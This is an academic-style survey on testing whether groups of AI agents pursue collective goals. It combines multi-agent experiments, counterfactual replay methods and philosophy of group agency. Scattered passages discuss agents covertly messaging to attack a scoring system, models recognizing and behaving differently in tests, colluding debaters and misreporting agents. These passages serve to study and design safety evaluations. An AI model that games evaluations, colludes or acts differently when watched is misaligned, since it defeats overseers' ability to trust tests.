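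In the games where members' interests broadly matched the group's, seeing more of the others' choices tended to raise the group's total payoff or leave it unchanged. In the games where those interests conflicted, it tended to lower the total, and the public-goods groups did best when members saw none of the others' individual choices. Ilami and Heydari explain that agents copy what they see, which helps when the group needs to agree but also spreads free-riding.

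This result bears more directly on goal pursuit than Riedl's does. A single agent that wanted the highest total payoff could ignore any information it did not need, so more information should not make it do worse. The public-goods groups therefore did not behave like one ideal agent with that goal. Longer prompts might confuse a weaker agent, and the study's model, Qwen2.5 7B, is small. But longer prompts of the same kind generally did no harm in the games without a conflict, so confusion is a less likely explanation.

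The evidence is limited. Each setting had only 12 runs, and all the agents were copies of one model. The test comparing the two kinds of game gave a p-value of 0.05, the lowest possible when comparing three games with three others. The study also does not rule out every other goal that someone might attribute to the groups.

Ilami and Heydari also kept the number of observation links at 40 and changed who could see whom. This hardly mattered in games without a conflict. In games with a conflict, groups did worst when they were made up of two communities joined by a bridge, because harmful habits became established within each community. The result is useful for managing such groups, but it concerns how behaviour spreads between members.

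### Changing the rules separately from the members

If a group's performance depends on its rules, better rules should improve it even if the members stay the same. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) tested this by varying a group's rules and its members' ability separately. The rules covered who sees which information, which reports count, how the group keeps a shared record, and how the final decision-maker sees that record.

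One task had 12 possible answers and 16 cards with clues, such as "the answer is neither K nor E". No single agent saw enough cards to work out the answer. Each agent copied its clues into a standard form, a checking rule compared the copies with the original cards, and a final agent answered from a table of the clues that passed. The group was right 26% of the time when three agents saw two cards each, 96% when three agents saw four cards each, and 100% when four agents divided all 16 cards between them.

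With good rules, groups of the small model Llama 3.1 8B beat the much larger Llama 3.3 70B by 58 percentage points. The larger model received the same cards and made as many calls, but did not have the checked table. In another task, several reports repeated the same wrong clue, and a rule that checked reports against the original records gave the smaller model a 68-point advantage. Han also tested versions in which a rule kept its form but no longer performed its function, to check that any improvement came from what the rule did and not just from the extra steps.

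When Han tested newer models on three other tasks, working rules helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 no more than broken ones did, apparently because the model could do the same work from the raw information. Working rules still helped DeepSeek V3.2 considerably. Correct answers alone therefore do not show whether a group relied on its procedures or on one capable member.

The guessing games leave open the possibility that a result depends on how clever a group's members are. This design can rule that out by showing that the result depends on how the group is organized. But Han wrote the rules and chose the tasks, and the groups did not repair a bad rule or decide what to aim for. The final answer also came from a single agent that had the task of finding it.

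Han came closer to a conflict of interests in a simulation where some agents could misreport what they knew to favour a private option. When the group checked 10% of the reports, its accuracy rose from about 27% to 54%. When checks could not reveal whether a report was false, punishment had no effect, whatever its size. The agents were simple programs rather than language models. Han then gave Llama and Mistral models the chance to misreport in a small trial, and they reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions, whatever the rules were. The trial therefore gave no evidence that rules can hold members to a group's goal.

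### A society that mostly did not answer

In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents that nobody had organized into teams on MoltBook, a social media platform for AI agents that has more than two million accounts. They added their own agents, which looked like ordinary members and posted tasks for the others to respond to.

The hardest tasks were 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions. Only 35 of them received any comments. At least one comment gave the right answer for four of those 35, and the discussion as a whole reached the right answer for three (8.6%). Answering the same 35 questions alone, GPT-5.2 got 14.3% right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 20.0%. On all 2,158 questions, the two models got 7.0% and 15.7% right.

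Li and colleagues then made the tasks easier. They posted 103 school mathematics problems and put some of the necessary facts in separate comments, so that an agent had to combine information from several others. Ninety-three of these posts received no response from ordinary members. The other ten received 12 attempted solutions, of which 11 were correct. Finally, the researchers posted 50 invitations to continue counting from a given number. Thirty-five received no reply, and only six replies continued the sequence correctly.

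The experiment is a good test of whether these agents pool information without anyone telling them to, and they rarely did. It is weaker evidence about whether the society has any ends, because the agents had no particular reason to care about the questions. The residents of a town may likewise ignore a puzzle that a stranger pins to a noticeboard, but they could still organize a flood defence together the next day.

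Li and colleagues define collective intelligence as a group doing better than its best member would alone. This is also different from having a goal. If one thermometer reads a degree too high and another a degree too low, their average is more accurate than either reading, but the thermometers have no goal. Conversely, a quarrelsome cabinet may pursue its policies for years while making worse decisions than its best minister would alone. Comparing a group's score with its members' scores therefore cannot show whether the group is an agent.

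### How well single models keep to a goal

A single language model can pursue a goal, so researchers also need to know how much of a group's persistence comes from its members. Everitt and colleagues included disturbances in their tests of single models. In one task, a model had to build two towers of nearly equal height. The environment had a 20% chance of replacing each action with a random one and a 20% chance of adding an irrelevant Wikipedia passage to its reply. Across the tasks, some models consistently used their abilities more fully than others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, and motivational prompts helped only somewhat.

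Arghal and colleagues found that a single model can also handle a blocked route. When a locked door stood between GPT-OSS-20B and its goal, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs. It had learned from its instructions what keys and doors do, so it did not have to discover this method itself. Other grids had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than when there was no key.

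Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, gave single agents a goal and then exposed them to competing objectives. In the hardest setting, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its original goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the word-pieces a model processes), though all the models drifted to some extent. Newer models may well drift less.

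If ten agents have the same instructions and each is this persistent, the group will probably keep pursuing the goal after many kinds of disturbance, and each member's own persistence would be enough to explain this. A group could even be more persistent than any of its members. Suppose nine agents vote on every action, and each has an independent 10% chance of having drifted to another goal. The chance that five or more have drifted is less than one in a thousand, so the majority will almost always vote for the original goal. The added persistence would come from the voting procedure, but the goal would still be the one that each member received. Voting would help much less if the agents drifted for the same reasons, as copies of the same model may.

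### Many agents converging on one target

Researchers may also have to judge a group after the event, without having run an experiment on it. In a constructed example, 1,000 agents in an evaluation are supposed to work separately. They find a way to exchange messages, and 600 of them then attack the same outside computer system. Their messages suggest they want to know how the evaluation is scored.

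These agents would be very different from the ones on MoltBook, which were free to talk to one another and mostly did not respond to the researchers' posts. Such an attack would show that large numbers of agents can share information and converge on a target without anyone planning it. That would matter for safety whether or not the group was an agent.

It would be much weaker evidence of a collective aim. An agent in an evaluation may have its own reason to find out how the scoring works, and hundreds of agents with that reason could find one another's messages useful, like people leaving a stadium who tell each other which gate is open. Nor would the 400 agents' lack of participation show whether the group had a collective aim. They might have had other jobs in a common plan, or there might have been no common plan.

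The messages could help to distinguish these explanations. The case for a collective aim would be stronger if agents gave up chances to improve their own results to help the others, or kept to an agreed plan after it had stopped being useful to them individually. But agents can write about a shared plan without being guided by it, so investigators would also need to run the same evaluation with the messages blocked, or with the scoring explained to some agents from the start. Without such comparisons, they could not tell whether the attack would have continued once individual agents had nothing to gain from it.

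## Designing a test of goal pursuit for a group of AI agents

A group of AI agents is software, so an experimenter can save the group's state halfway through a task, copy it and continue each copy under different conditions. For example, investigators can rerun the agents in an attack with their messages blocked. This isn't possible with a crowd or a market, and although Gordon could repeat an experiment on an ant colony, by then the colony was older and had already been through it once.

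This makes some counterfactual questions much easier to answer. To say what would have happened in the offices yesterday if the fans had been on, we had to infer yesterday's conditions and calculate the result from a model. With a saved group, the experimenter can restore the state from noon yesterday and rerun it with the fans on.

### Restoring a saved group

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that anyone who blames an agent's failure on something in its history should support the claim with a replay, in which the researcher restores the agent's state at that point, changes only the suspected part of its history and lets it continue. Reading the finished record is not enough, because an event in the record may have accompanied the failure without causing it. For the same reason, reading the record is not enough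 to show that a group persisted because it had a goal.

Errors in restoring a state can be easy to miss. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a simulated task at 24 points. A fixed program, not a language model, chose the actions, and its tools failed at random either 5% or 20% of the time. The copies restored from each save all agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases at the lower failure rate and 20 at the higher one. The software used a stream of random numbers to decide which tool calls failed, and the save did not record the original run's position in that stream. When the researchers also saved that position, all 24 restored runs matched the original. The final score was the same in every case, so comparing only the scores would not have revealed the problem.

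Language models add their own randomness. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that models on a provider's servers can give different answers even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove random choice, because rounding varies slightly with the number of requests the servers process together. A model running alone on the experimenter's machine with a fixed random seed gave exactly the same answers when replayed.

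With a hosted model, the experimenter can only compare many restored copies. If 70 of 100 unchanged copies reach the target and 40 of 100 changed copies do, the change lowers the success rate by about 30 percentage points, but this does not show which of the 70 successful runs would have failed with the change. The unchanged copies must go through the same saving and restoring as the changed ones. *ReplayRCA* (2026) does this for single agents. It checks that the restored environment reproduces every earlier response byte for byte, then replays the agent's own original action as a placebo.

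Some things outside the group cannot be restored between runs. An email stays sent, and a website may have changed since the first run. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) lists irreversible operations and changing external services among the limits on such comparisons. Shah used imitation tools. Editing the members' memories also requires care. Suppose an experimenter deletes a group's decision to reserve a server from its members' memories but leaves the reservation in place. The members are then in a situation that their edited history could not have produced, so their reaction may be poor evidence of what they would have done without the decision.

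### Ten members with a fixed rule

Riedl's game, in which ten members choose numbers that must add up to a hidden target, is simple enough to illustrate a whole protocol. In the version constructed for this example, play continues after the group hits the target, and the members learn the size of the error as well as its direction.

Suppose every member follows a fixed rule: add 1 after "too low", subtract 1 after "too high" and otherwise keep the same number. All ten start at 6, so their total is 60. If the target is 100, the total reaches it in four rounds. If the experimenter then moves the target to 130, the total reaches it in three more rounds.

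Suppose instead that when the total is 100, the experimenter forces one member to choose 1 from then on. The total drops to 91, the other nine members each move from 10 to 11, and the total returns to 100. An observer might conclude that the group wants to hit the target and makes up for a member who cannot do its share.

However, the members are only doing what the torpedo's steering did. Their compensation also depends on a convenient choice of numbers. If the experimenter holds the member at 6, the total falls to 96 and the other nine all move up together. The group then alternates between 105 and 96 until the game ends.

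### Swapping "too high" and "too low"

To test whether the group adapts to changed consequences, the experimenter restores it to a total of 60 and swaps the words "too high" and "too low" for the rest of the game. The members now receive the message "too high by 40", and each subtracts 1. The total falls by 10 a round until it reaches 0, where it stays.

A group that learns could recover by noticing that the reported error grows after every correction. If noticing took three rounds, the total would be down to 30, and the group would need another seven rounds to reach 100 at 10 per round.

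The swap tests whether the members change their policy when its effects reverse, although it may look like only a false signal. The experimenter could send exactly the same messages truthfully by counting the total as 500 minus the sum of the members' numbers and setting the target at 400. A sum of 60 would then count as 440, which is too high by 40, and choosing higher numbers would lower the total. Since the members cannot tell the two versions apart, both test the same thing.

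Groups of language models can look successful without adapting in this way. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player paid 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool ended below 120 units, everyone lost their remaining units with probability *p*. If everyone pays a fair share of 20 units, each player keeps 20, while if no one pays, each keeps an average of 40(1 − *p*). To get the highest average payoff, the group should therefore pay nothing when *p* is below a half and exactly 120 units when it is above.

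The researchers tested five models, each playing with copies of itself. Four paid almost the same at every risk above zero, and four paid even when there was no risk. Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target in every game, nearly always because each copy paid 2 in every round. If the researchers had tested only high risks, these groups would have seemed to be working to prevent a catastrophe.

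The original instructions never stated the players' goal, which partly explains these results. When Huynh and colleagues added that only the player's own final payoff mattered, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 almost stopped paying at zero risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna paid clearly more at high risk than at low risk, about 20 units at 90% and 8 at 10%. Strong risk aversion could explain why other models paid a full share at 10% risk, but not why they paid at zero risk.

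### Separating the group from its members

A group may recover from the swap without having a goal of its own. If every member is instructed to help hit the target, each can detect the growing error and reverse its own rule. The experimenter therefore needs members with different goals and a procedure for reaching a joint decision.

Suppose three members want the total to be as close as possible to 60, four want 100 and three want 180. The members now set the target instead of the experimenter. Each votes for a total, and the group adopts the median vote, which is 100. They then choose numbers in rounds as before, and everyone learns the total after each round.

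The median makes tactical voting pointless. A member who wants 180 already votes above the median, so a higher vote changes nothing, and a vote below the median could only move the result further from 180. But the members don't have to follow the vote when they choose their numbers. If each acts only on its private goal, the three who want 180 will choose 50, the highest number allowed, and the other seven will choose 0. The total will be 150, and nobody can get closer to what they want by changing their own number.

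The experimenter can now compare a one-agent model, in which the group pursues the total it voted for, with a member-level model, in which each member pursues their own private goal.

| Intervention | One-agent model | Member-level model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 150 |
| Nobody may choose a number above 40 | 100 | 120 |
| The three who wanted 180 now want 130, and the group votes again | 100 | 130 |
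| The four who wanted 100 now want 120, and the group votes again | 120 | 150 |

An intervention does not help distinguish the two models if both predict the same result. For example, when three members want 180 and the experimenter fixes one member's choice at 0, the other two choose 50 each, and both models predict a total of 100.

Real members will make mistakes and take time to react, so the experimenter has to estimate some quantities from data. These might include how often members make mistakes and, in the member-level model, how much weight each member gives to the vote compared with its private goal. The experimenter could estimate them from runs that change private goals, then hold them fixed and compare the two models on a different kind of intervention, such as the limit of 40. The member-level model is a much stronger rival than the baseline in Jørgensen and colleagues' voting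 simulation, which ignored the interventions.

Each model should give probabilities for the possible totals, so that the experimenter can compare the two as Orseau and colleagues compared agent and device descriptions. If one model gives each observed result a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.5, after 20 independent runs the first has given the full set of results a probability 1.2²⁰, or about 38, times as high. On average, this comparison favours the model with the lower Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a predicted distribution is from the real one. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest this measure for applications other than their voting simulation.

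The prompts should explain the vote without ordering anyone to obey it. Otherwise, a member-level model in which everybody follows orders will match the one-agent model in every row of the table.

### Imperfect and unsettled strategies

In an appendix on applications, Jørgensen and colleagues explain that their allowance for imperfect rationality also covers members that follow a learning rule. The experimenter still has to choose a margin of error. If a total must be within 5 of a model's prediction to fit that model, no total can fit both models in any row of the table. With a margin of 20, a total of 110 would fit both when the limit is 40.

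Some groups may never settle on a total. Most of the groups of models that Maini and colleagues studied did not improve from one game to the next, so an experimenter who waits for such a group to finish learning could wait indefinitely. It would be better to fix the number of rounds in advance and have each model predict the range of totals over the last ten rounds, including any regular swings.

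Jørgensen and colleagues also recommend empirical game-theoretic analysis. A researcher treats each complete policy as a single move in a larger game and estimates the payoffs by running the policies together. A policy that changes an agent's number every round still counts as one move, so the larger game can have a stable outcome even if the numbers keep changing. The researcher could then ask whether a single agent choosing all the policies would have picked the same combination as in that outcome.

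Huynh and colleagues built a game of this kind with their five models as the policies, and simulated agents that tend to copy whoever earns more. In a population of six, copying favoured Qwen3-235B, which paid less than the others in its group. At a risk of 90%, groups then reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% when the researchers picked models at random. With 30 agents, copying favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk. Population size can therefore affect whether the surviving policies serve the group.

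The appendix also applies the test to AI debate, where two AIs argue opposite sides so that a judge can find the truth. Debate is a safeguard only if the two do not collude, so here the experimenter hopes that the one-agent model will fail. The experimenter could raise one debater's reward for exposing the other's mistakes. If that debater still ignored mistakes that it could point out when debating an unfamiliar opponent, the two might be pursuing a joint aim.

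### Members that recognize the test

A game in which ten agents guess numbers looks very much like an experiment. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 language models records of tests and of ordinary use and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of ordinary use. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families.

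A model may behave the same way even when it recognizes a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are in a test. But it also describes a model that researchers trained to behave differently when it recognized a test, and an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to know about the evaluation.

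An agent that recognizes an experiment on cooperation may follow the group's vote because it thinks that is the correct answer, which could make the group look more unified than it is. To check for this, the experimenter could present the same choices and payoffs as ordinary work, such as ten agents dividing up computing time, and see whether the group behaves the same way.

After a run, the experimenter can also use saved states to restore copies of the members and ask them whether they thought it was a test, without alerting the group that continues. Their answers would have to be treated with caution because, as Li and colleagues point out, the question itself may raise suspicion and a model may not answer honestly.

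### Replacing the members

Replacing a member is another useful intervention, but the result may depend on how much slack the group has. In Huynh and colleagues' experiment, groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target. When a Qwen3-235B agent replaced one of them, the groups reached it in only 11 of 30 games, because the newcomer usually paid nothing in the last round. Groups of Grok 4.20 agents coped with the same newcomer because they had already been paying far more than necessary, not because they noticed the shortfall and made it up.

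With software agents, an experimenter can also test where a group's goal is stored. In one set of copies, all ten voters are replaced by new members who privately want a different total but inherit the record of the vote. If the new members still keep the total at 100, the goal is stored in the record and the procedure. If they drift to a total that suits them, the goal depended on the original members. In a second set, the original members stay but lose the record and their memory of it, which shows whether they keep to 100 without a decision to refer to.

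### The number of runs

Researchers could easily run a basic version of the protocol. A game with ten members and 20 rounds takes 200 calls to a language model, so running the four situations in the table with 100 copies each would take 80,000 calls. Ilami and Heydari made about 216,000 calls for their 1,080 games, using a small model on their own machines. Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with commercial models.

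If each of the ten members can have any of three private goals, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, ways to assign them. Testing every combination, with 100 copies of each, would take about 1.2 billion calls. If the members are identical copies and nobody can tell them apart, only the number of members with each goal matters. That leaves 66 combinations and about 1.3 million calls.

Agents already at work in a company usually have different tools, instructions and histories, so this shortcut is not available. The experimenter would have to focus on the few interventions where the predictions of the one-agent and member-level models differ most, and would need a reasonably good member-level model to find them.

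## What passing a test shows about a group

Suppose a group of AI agents keeps to the total it voted for under every intervention in the protocol, and the one-agent model predicts its choices much better than the member-level model does. An interpretivist would conclude that the group is an agent, because on that view to be an agent is to be predictable in this way. Functionalists hold that a system has beliefs and goals only if it has internal states that play the right causal roles, so they would treat the result as evidence about the group's internal states. Some critics would not accept it even as evidence, either because the verdict depends on how the experimenter set up the test or because they think an account of the members would do better.

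### Whether the frame decides the verdict

David Abel and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every measurement of agency depends on choices the observer makes. They start from four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its actions to pursue them. They argue that each condition requires a separate choice.

When a person holds a stick, we can draw the boundary around the person alone or around the person and the stick. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that whether something is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables we include. Goals are too easy to find, since we can say that a broken thermostat set permanently to 20 degrees wants 20 degrees, or that a rock wants to convince everyone it is a rock, so we need a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. A fixed rule that gives different outputs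 for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if the rule itself has to change.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. They describe their argument as philosophical, without a formal proof, and leave open how an observer should choose a frame. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* objects that agency would then be a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system.

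This objection seems to confuse a conditional verdict with an arbitrary one. A passenger walking forwards through a train may be moving at 5 km/h relative to the carriage and 105 km/h relative to the ground, and both speeds are facts about the passenger. It is likewise a fact about the office with orchids that its workers learn to keep the windows shut when the landlord redirects the duct. Two experimenters who use the same variables and interventions should get the same result, whatever their perspectives.

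Nobody has a general formula for converting a verdict about agency from one frame to another, as physicists can with speed. But sometimes one frame explains the verdict in another. Adding the manager's orders to the model of the office, for example, shows why the windows looked like decisions in the smaller model. The actor and the critic are a harder case, because the one-agent and two-agent models are each correct for the interventions they allow.

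A test that needs a frame may still give the same verdict in every plausible frame. Abel and colleagues claim that two plausible sets of variables sometimes give opposite answers, so some groups may still pass under all of them. A stadium crowd stops looking like a collective agent once we include each person's wish to go home. But if a group still passes after the experimenter has added its members' goals, lengthened the timescale and moved the boundary, the choice of frame is no longer a good reason to dismiss the result.

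### Goals without a precise description

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a measurement shows only how well a modelling framework fits a system.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples concern MacDermott and colleagues' measure. In a grid with no cheese, every path is equally good for finding cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random looks the same as one that is searching. If a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. The measure handles the first case by giving a score of zero for any goal the system cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that whether the mouse affects the outcome in the second case depends on how we model its moves. These examples are less of a problem for an experimenter than for an observer, because an experimenter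 can put cheese in the grid to test whether the mouse is looking for it.

A more serious problem is deciding how precisely to describe a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. An experimenter could swap the piece for another or feed the mouse beforehand, but there will always be more descriptions to tell apart. Similarly, a trade union might want higher wages, or it might want its members to earn more than a rival union's. Lowering the rival's wages could distinguish these two aims, but not every other aim someone might think of. An experimenter should therefore report the result of a test as the set of goals that still fit.

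Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that can smell the cheese and see what the other decides. If one walks away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell, and the other's best move depends on which. Game theory can represent this, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This makes groups hard to study, because their members nearly always influence one another. The difficulty limits what we can find out, but as Rajcic and Søgaard note, failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent.

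Looking inside the system may not help either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but it did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. But an experimenter could probably have told the networks apart by giving them new examples to classify, so a test of behaviour can succeed where inspecting the parts fails.

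They suggest simulating several agents and observing features such as persistence under varying constraints, without first defining the agents' goals. They also accept that goal measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions prominently.

### Two committees with the same members

Philosophers have invented systems that behave like agents but seem not to be agents. Christopher Peacocke imagined a brainless human body that a computer on Mars controls by radio. It behaves just as a person would, so interpretivism seems to count it as an agent. A wider set of interventions easily distinguishes it from a person, because jamming the radio would make the body collapse.

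David Strohmaier devised a harder case specifically about groups. A philosophy department fills its committees by drawing names from an urn, and by chance the same five people make up the teaching committee and the public engagement committee. The committees are still two groups, with different duties. At a teaching committee meeting, the five decide to hide alarm clocks around the department to disrupt lectures. The prank was the teaching committee's idea, but the two committees' outward behaviour is identical because they have the same members.

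An interpretivist could reply that the committees would behave differently if somebody asked them about the prank. Strohmaier therefore changes the story. Each committee can now dissolve itself or the other simply by intending to. At a joint meeting, the members toss a coin. If it lands heads, each committee intends to dissolve itself, and if it lands tails, each intends to dissolve the other. Either way, both committees cease to exist immediately, so nobody can question them afterwards. Questioning them beforehand would not help, because the coin has not yet landed. The five members know which committee dissolved which, but an observer who sees only the committees' outward behaviour cannot tell.

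Strohmaier concludes that interpretivism leaves out a fact about the groups, and that functionalism can include it. For example, each committee might have a representation of itself, realized in how its members think of their meetings. An intention would then belong to the committee whose self-representation it was connected to.

An intervention could reveal the difference. Suppose that, on the morning of the meeting, the university had secretly suspended the teaching committee's power to dissolve anything. If the coin had then landed heads, the public engagement committee would have dissolved itself and the teaching committee would have survived. If it had landed tails, the public engagement committee would have dissolved the teaching committee and survived. The two cases therefore differ in what would have happened, and an outside observer could have seen the difference.

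However, we have to know how the coin landed to say which committee would have survived on the actual occasion. If the committees consisted of AI agents, an experimenter could restore their saved state, including the position in the stream of random numbers, and rerun the meeting with the power suspended. With human committees, we would have to ask somebody who was there. Strohmaier's example is a good argument against relying only on what an outsider can observe, but a weaker one against tests that allow reruns or inside information. He thinks an interpretivist who counts a group's internal discussions as behaviour no longer holds a distinctive view, so he might say that anyone who uses such tests has already given up interpretivism for functionalism, which an experimenter can accept.

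### A group that looks up its answers

Ned Block's objection is harder to answer with more experiments. In 1981 he described a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length. Programmers have worked out all the replies in advance, and the machine only looks up the right one. It would converse like an intelligent person, yet Block denied that it would have any intelligence of its own.

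A group could work the same way. Suppose ten clerks play the game in which their numbers must add up to a target, using a book that lists ten numbers for every possible history of messages. If they learn only whether each total was too high, too low or correct, a book for 20 rounds needs about 1.7 billion entries, which a computer could easily store. If the experimenter can move the target anywhere from 0 to 500 between rounds, and the clerks learn the exact error each time, the book needs about 2 × 10⁵¹ entries.

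The book already has an entry for every history the clerks might face, so no set of interventions that reaches them only through these messages could reveal that they are looking up answers. But if the range of interventions is wide, such a book is physically impossible to produce, so a pass is good evidence that a real group is not looking up its answers. This physical limit does not answer Block if the claim is that passing is all there is to being an agent, because his machine only has to be conceivable to be a counterexample.

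An experimenter can also intervene on the book. Changing one entry affects what the clerks do only after one exact history. If a group instead works from a record of its goal, changing that record from 100 to 120 changes what the group does in nearly every situation. If the clerks turn out to have a book, Kenton and colleagues' approach suggests that the agency lies with whoever wrote it, since they would have written different entries if the numbers had different effects.

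### Taking the members' word for it

In *Explaining collective agency*, Fabian Corver argues that the main evidence for what a group believes and intends should be the beliefs and intentions of the members involved in its internal processes. This fits Strohmaier's committees well, since their members know which committee decided what.

Corver's proposal works less well for groups whose members misunderstand how the group behaves. The staff of an airline may sincerely believe that it puts safety first, even though it postpones inspections whenever they become expensive. An experimenter could use the staff's account to choose a test, such as varying the price of inspections, but give the result more weight than the account. The proposal also cannot cover insect colonies unless the insects have the necessary beliefs and intentions.

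*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* examines how a system's components work individually and together, without relying on its members' attitudes. It proposes three ordered classes of information processing. On this view, only systems capable of the highest class can have genuine agency, so passing a behavioural test is never enough to show that a group has it.

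### Whether the group can make a promise

Pettit argues in *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent* (2014) that, in practice, only the way a group deals with other people can establish that it is an agent, although the evidence may be indirect. For individual human beings, the way they deal with their impersonal surroundings can also be relevant. All the groups we recognize as agents can make contracts and commitments. If Pettit is right, no experiment with windows, feeders or number games could show that a group is an agent.

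Pettit's demand is more plausible as a claim about human groups than as a general rule. The members' own aims are often enough to explain how a crowd deals with its surroundings, whereas a company that signs a contract commits employees who had no part in the decision and some who opposed it. As a general rule, the demand is too strict, since it would exclude the ant colonies and beehives that Pettit later accepted as organic agents.

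For groups of language models, the demand may instead be too easy to meet. Someone could connect a chatbot to ten agents that never communicate with one another. The chatbot could call itself "we", negotiate a price and sign a contract without affecting what the ten agents do. In his 2023 account, Pettit lists authorizing a voice separately from constructing one. The chatbot is a voice, but the agents have not authorized it to speak for them.

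An experimenter can test whether a spokesperson's promises affect what the group does. Suppose ten agents share a computer, and a customer asks their spokesperson to reserve 40 hours of computing time by Friday. The experimenter saves the state of all ten agents just before the spokesperson answers, then runs copies from that point. In half of the copies the spokesperson promises the 40 hours, and in the other half it declines. Each member then gets an opportunity to earn more by using the computing time for its own work. If the members keep 40 hours free equally often in both sets of copies, the promise has no effect on the group.

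If the promise has an effect, the experimenter can replace the spokesperson and see whether the group still keeps the promise. Ten agents with separate instructions to honour the spokesperson's promises would also pass this test. But employees at many companies similarly keep the company's promises because their jobs require it.

### Members who vote against what they believe

Even if a group can make commitments, tactical voting by its members may make its judgments unpredictable to someone who looks only at the group. Moen shows in *Redundant Group Agency* (2019) that such voting can lead a group to deny something all its members know to be true, which violates List and Pettit's requirement that an agent's beliefs track the facts.

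In Moen's example, the three members of a political party all believe that greenhouse-gas emissions cause global warming. Two of them oppose policies to cut emissions, and they reject the statement that the party should support such policies if emissions cause warming. To make sure that the party doesn't support the policies, they also vote against the claim that emissions cause warming, so the party adopts a false belief. An observer who expected the party to follow the evidence would have been wrong, but one who knew what the members wanted would understand the vote.

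In Moen's account, the two opponents have little need to lie, because their votes already defeat the conditional statement. Lying matters more when honest voting would produce a result the liars don't want, as it would have for the colleague who could avoid a slow train only by voting that it was unsafe.

List and Pettit had shown that members gain nothing by voting tactically if the group decides each claim independently and extra support for a claim can never cause the group to reject it. This is difficult to arrange when the claims are logically connected, so they also suggested encouraging members to care more about reasons than about outcomes. Moen replies that this makes group agency an idealization, whereas the intentional stance is supposed to work on real groups. But some procedures, such as taking the median vote on a target total, give real members no reason to vote tactically.

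An experiment can measure how much this matters for a particular group. The experimenter could leave the evidence about warming unchanged and remove the policy vote from the agenda. If the party then accepts that emissions cause warming, its earlier judgment depended on what its members stood to gain. The experimenter could also check whether the party acts on its official belief. If it refuses to buy a coastal headquarters because the sea is rising, it may have been misrepresenting its view, as individuals sometimes do. Moen sees no good reason to think the party's judgment was insincere, but such a refusal would be one.

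Moen claims that treating a group as an agent works less reliably than treating an individual as one, because an individual does not contain smaller agents with their own strategies. But an observer may also fail to predict that a person will deny the evidence about warming to avoid changing how they live. If predictive success is what matters, the frequency of such failures is more important than their source, and that frequency will differ from one group to another.

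Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, draws on the work of the psychologist Michael Tomasello to reach a stronger conclusion. She argues that collective behaviour consists of individuals aligning their intentions, and that there is no need to suppose a group agent exists as well. If some hunters want hares and others want antelopes, they might decide by majority rule. List and Pettit treat the result of such a procedure as the group's own attitude, while Spiegel treats it as a combination of the individuals' intentions.

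Tomasello's work suggests a way to tell whether individuals have a common goal. When chimpanzees hunt a monkey, they coordinate their movements, but after the catch each tries to take the whole prize. This suggests that they had no common goal, which the chase alone did not show. But no such observation will settle Spiegel's disagreement with List and Pettit, because both sides would predict the same behaviour. Suppose a group's new members keep to an old decision that none of them likes. List and Pettit could say that the group still has its goal. Spiegel could say that the new members accept the group's rules because they all want to belong to it.

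### What a robust agent must know

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that does well under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned at least an approximate causal model of that environment. They present this as a more precise version of a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, which people often take to mean that any good regulator must have a model of what it regulates.

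A constructed example shows how an outsider can infer what a group knows from its decisions. Every evening, a team forecasts whether a road will be icy the next morning, scoring a point for each correct forecast. The road ices over on 60% of nights when a nearby drain is blocked and on 10% when the drain is clear. An outsider who does not know these figures can work them out from the forecasts.

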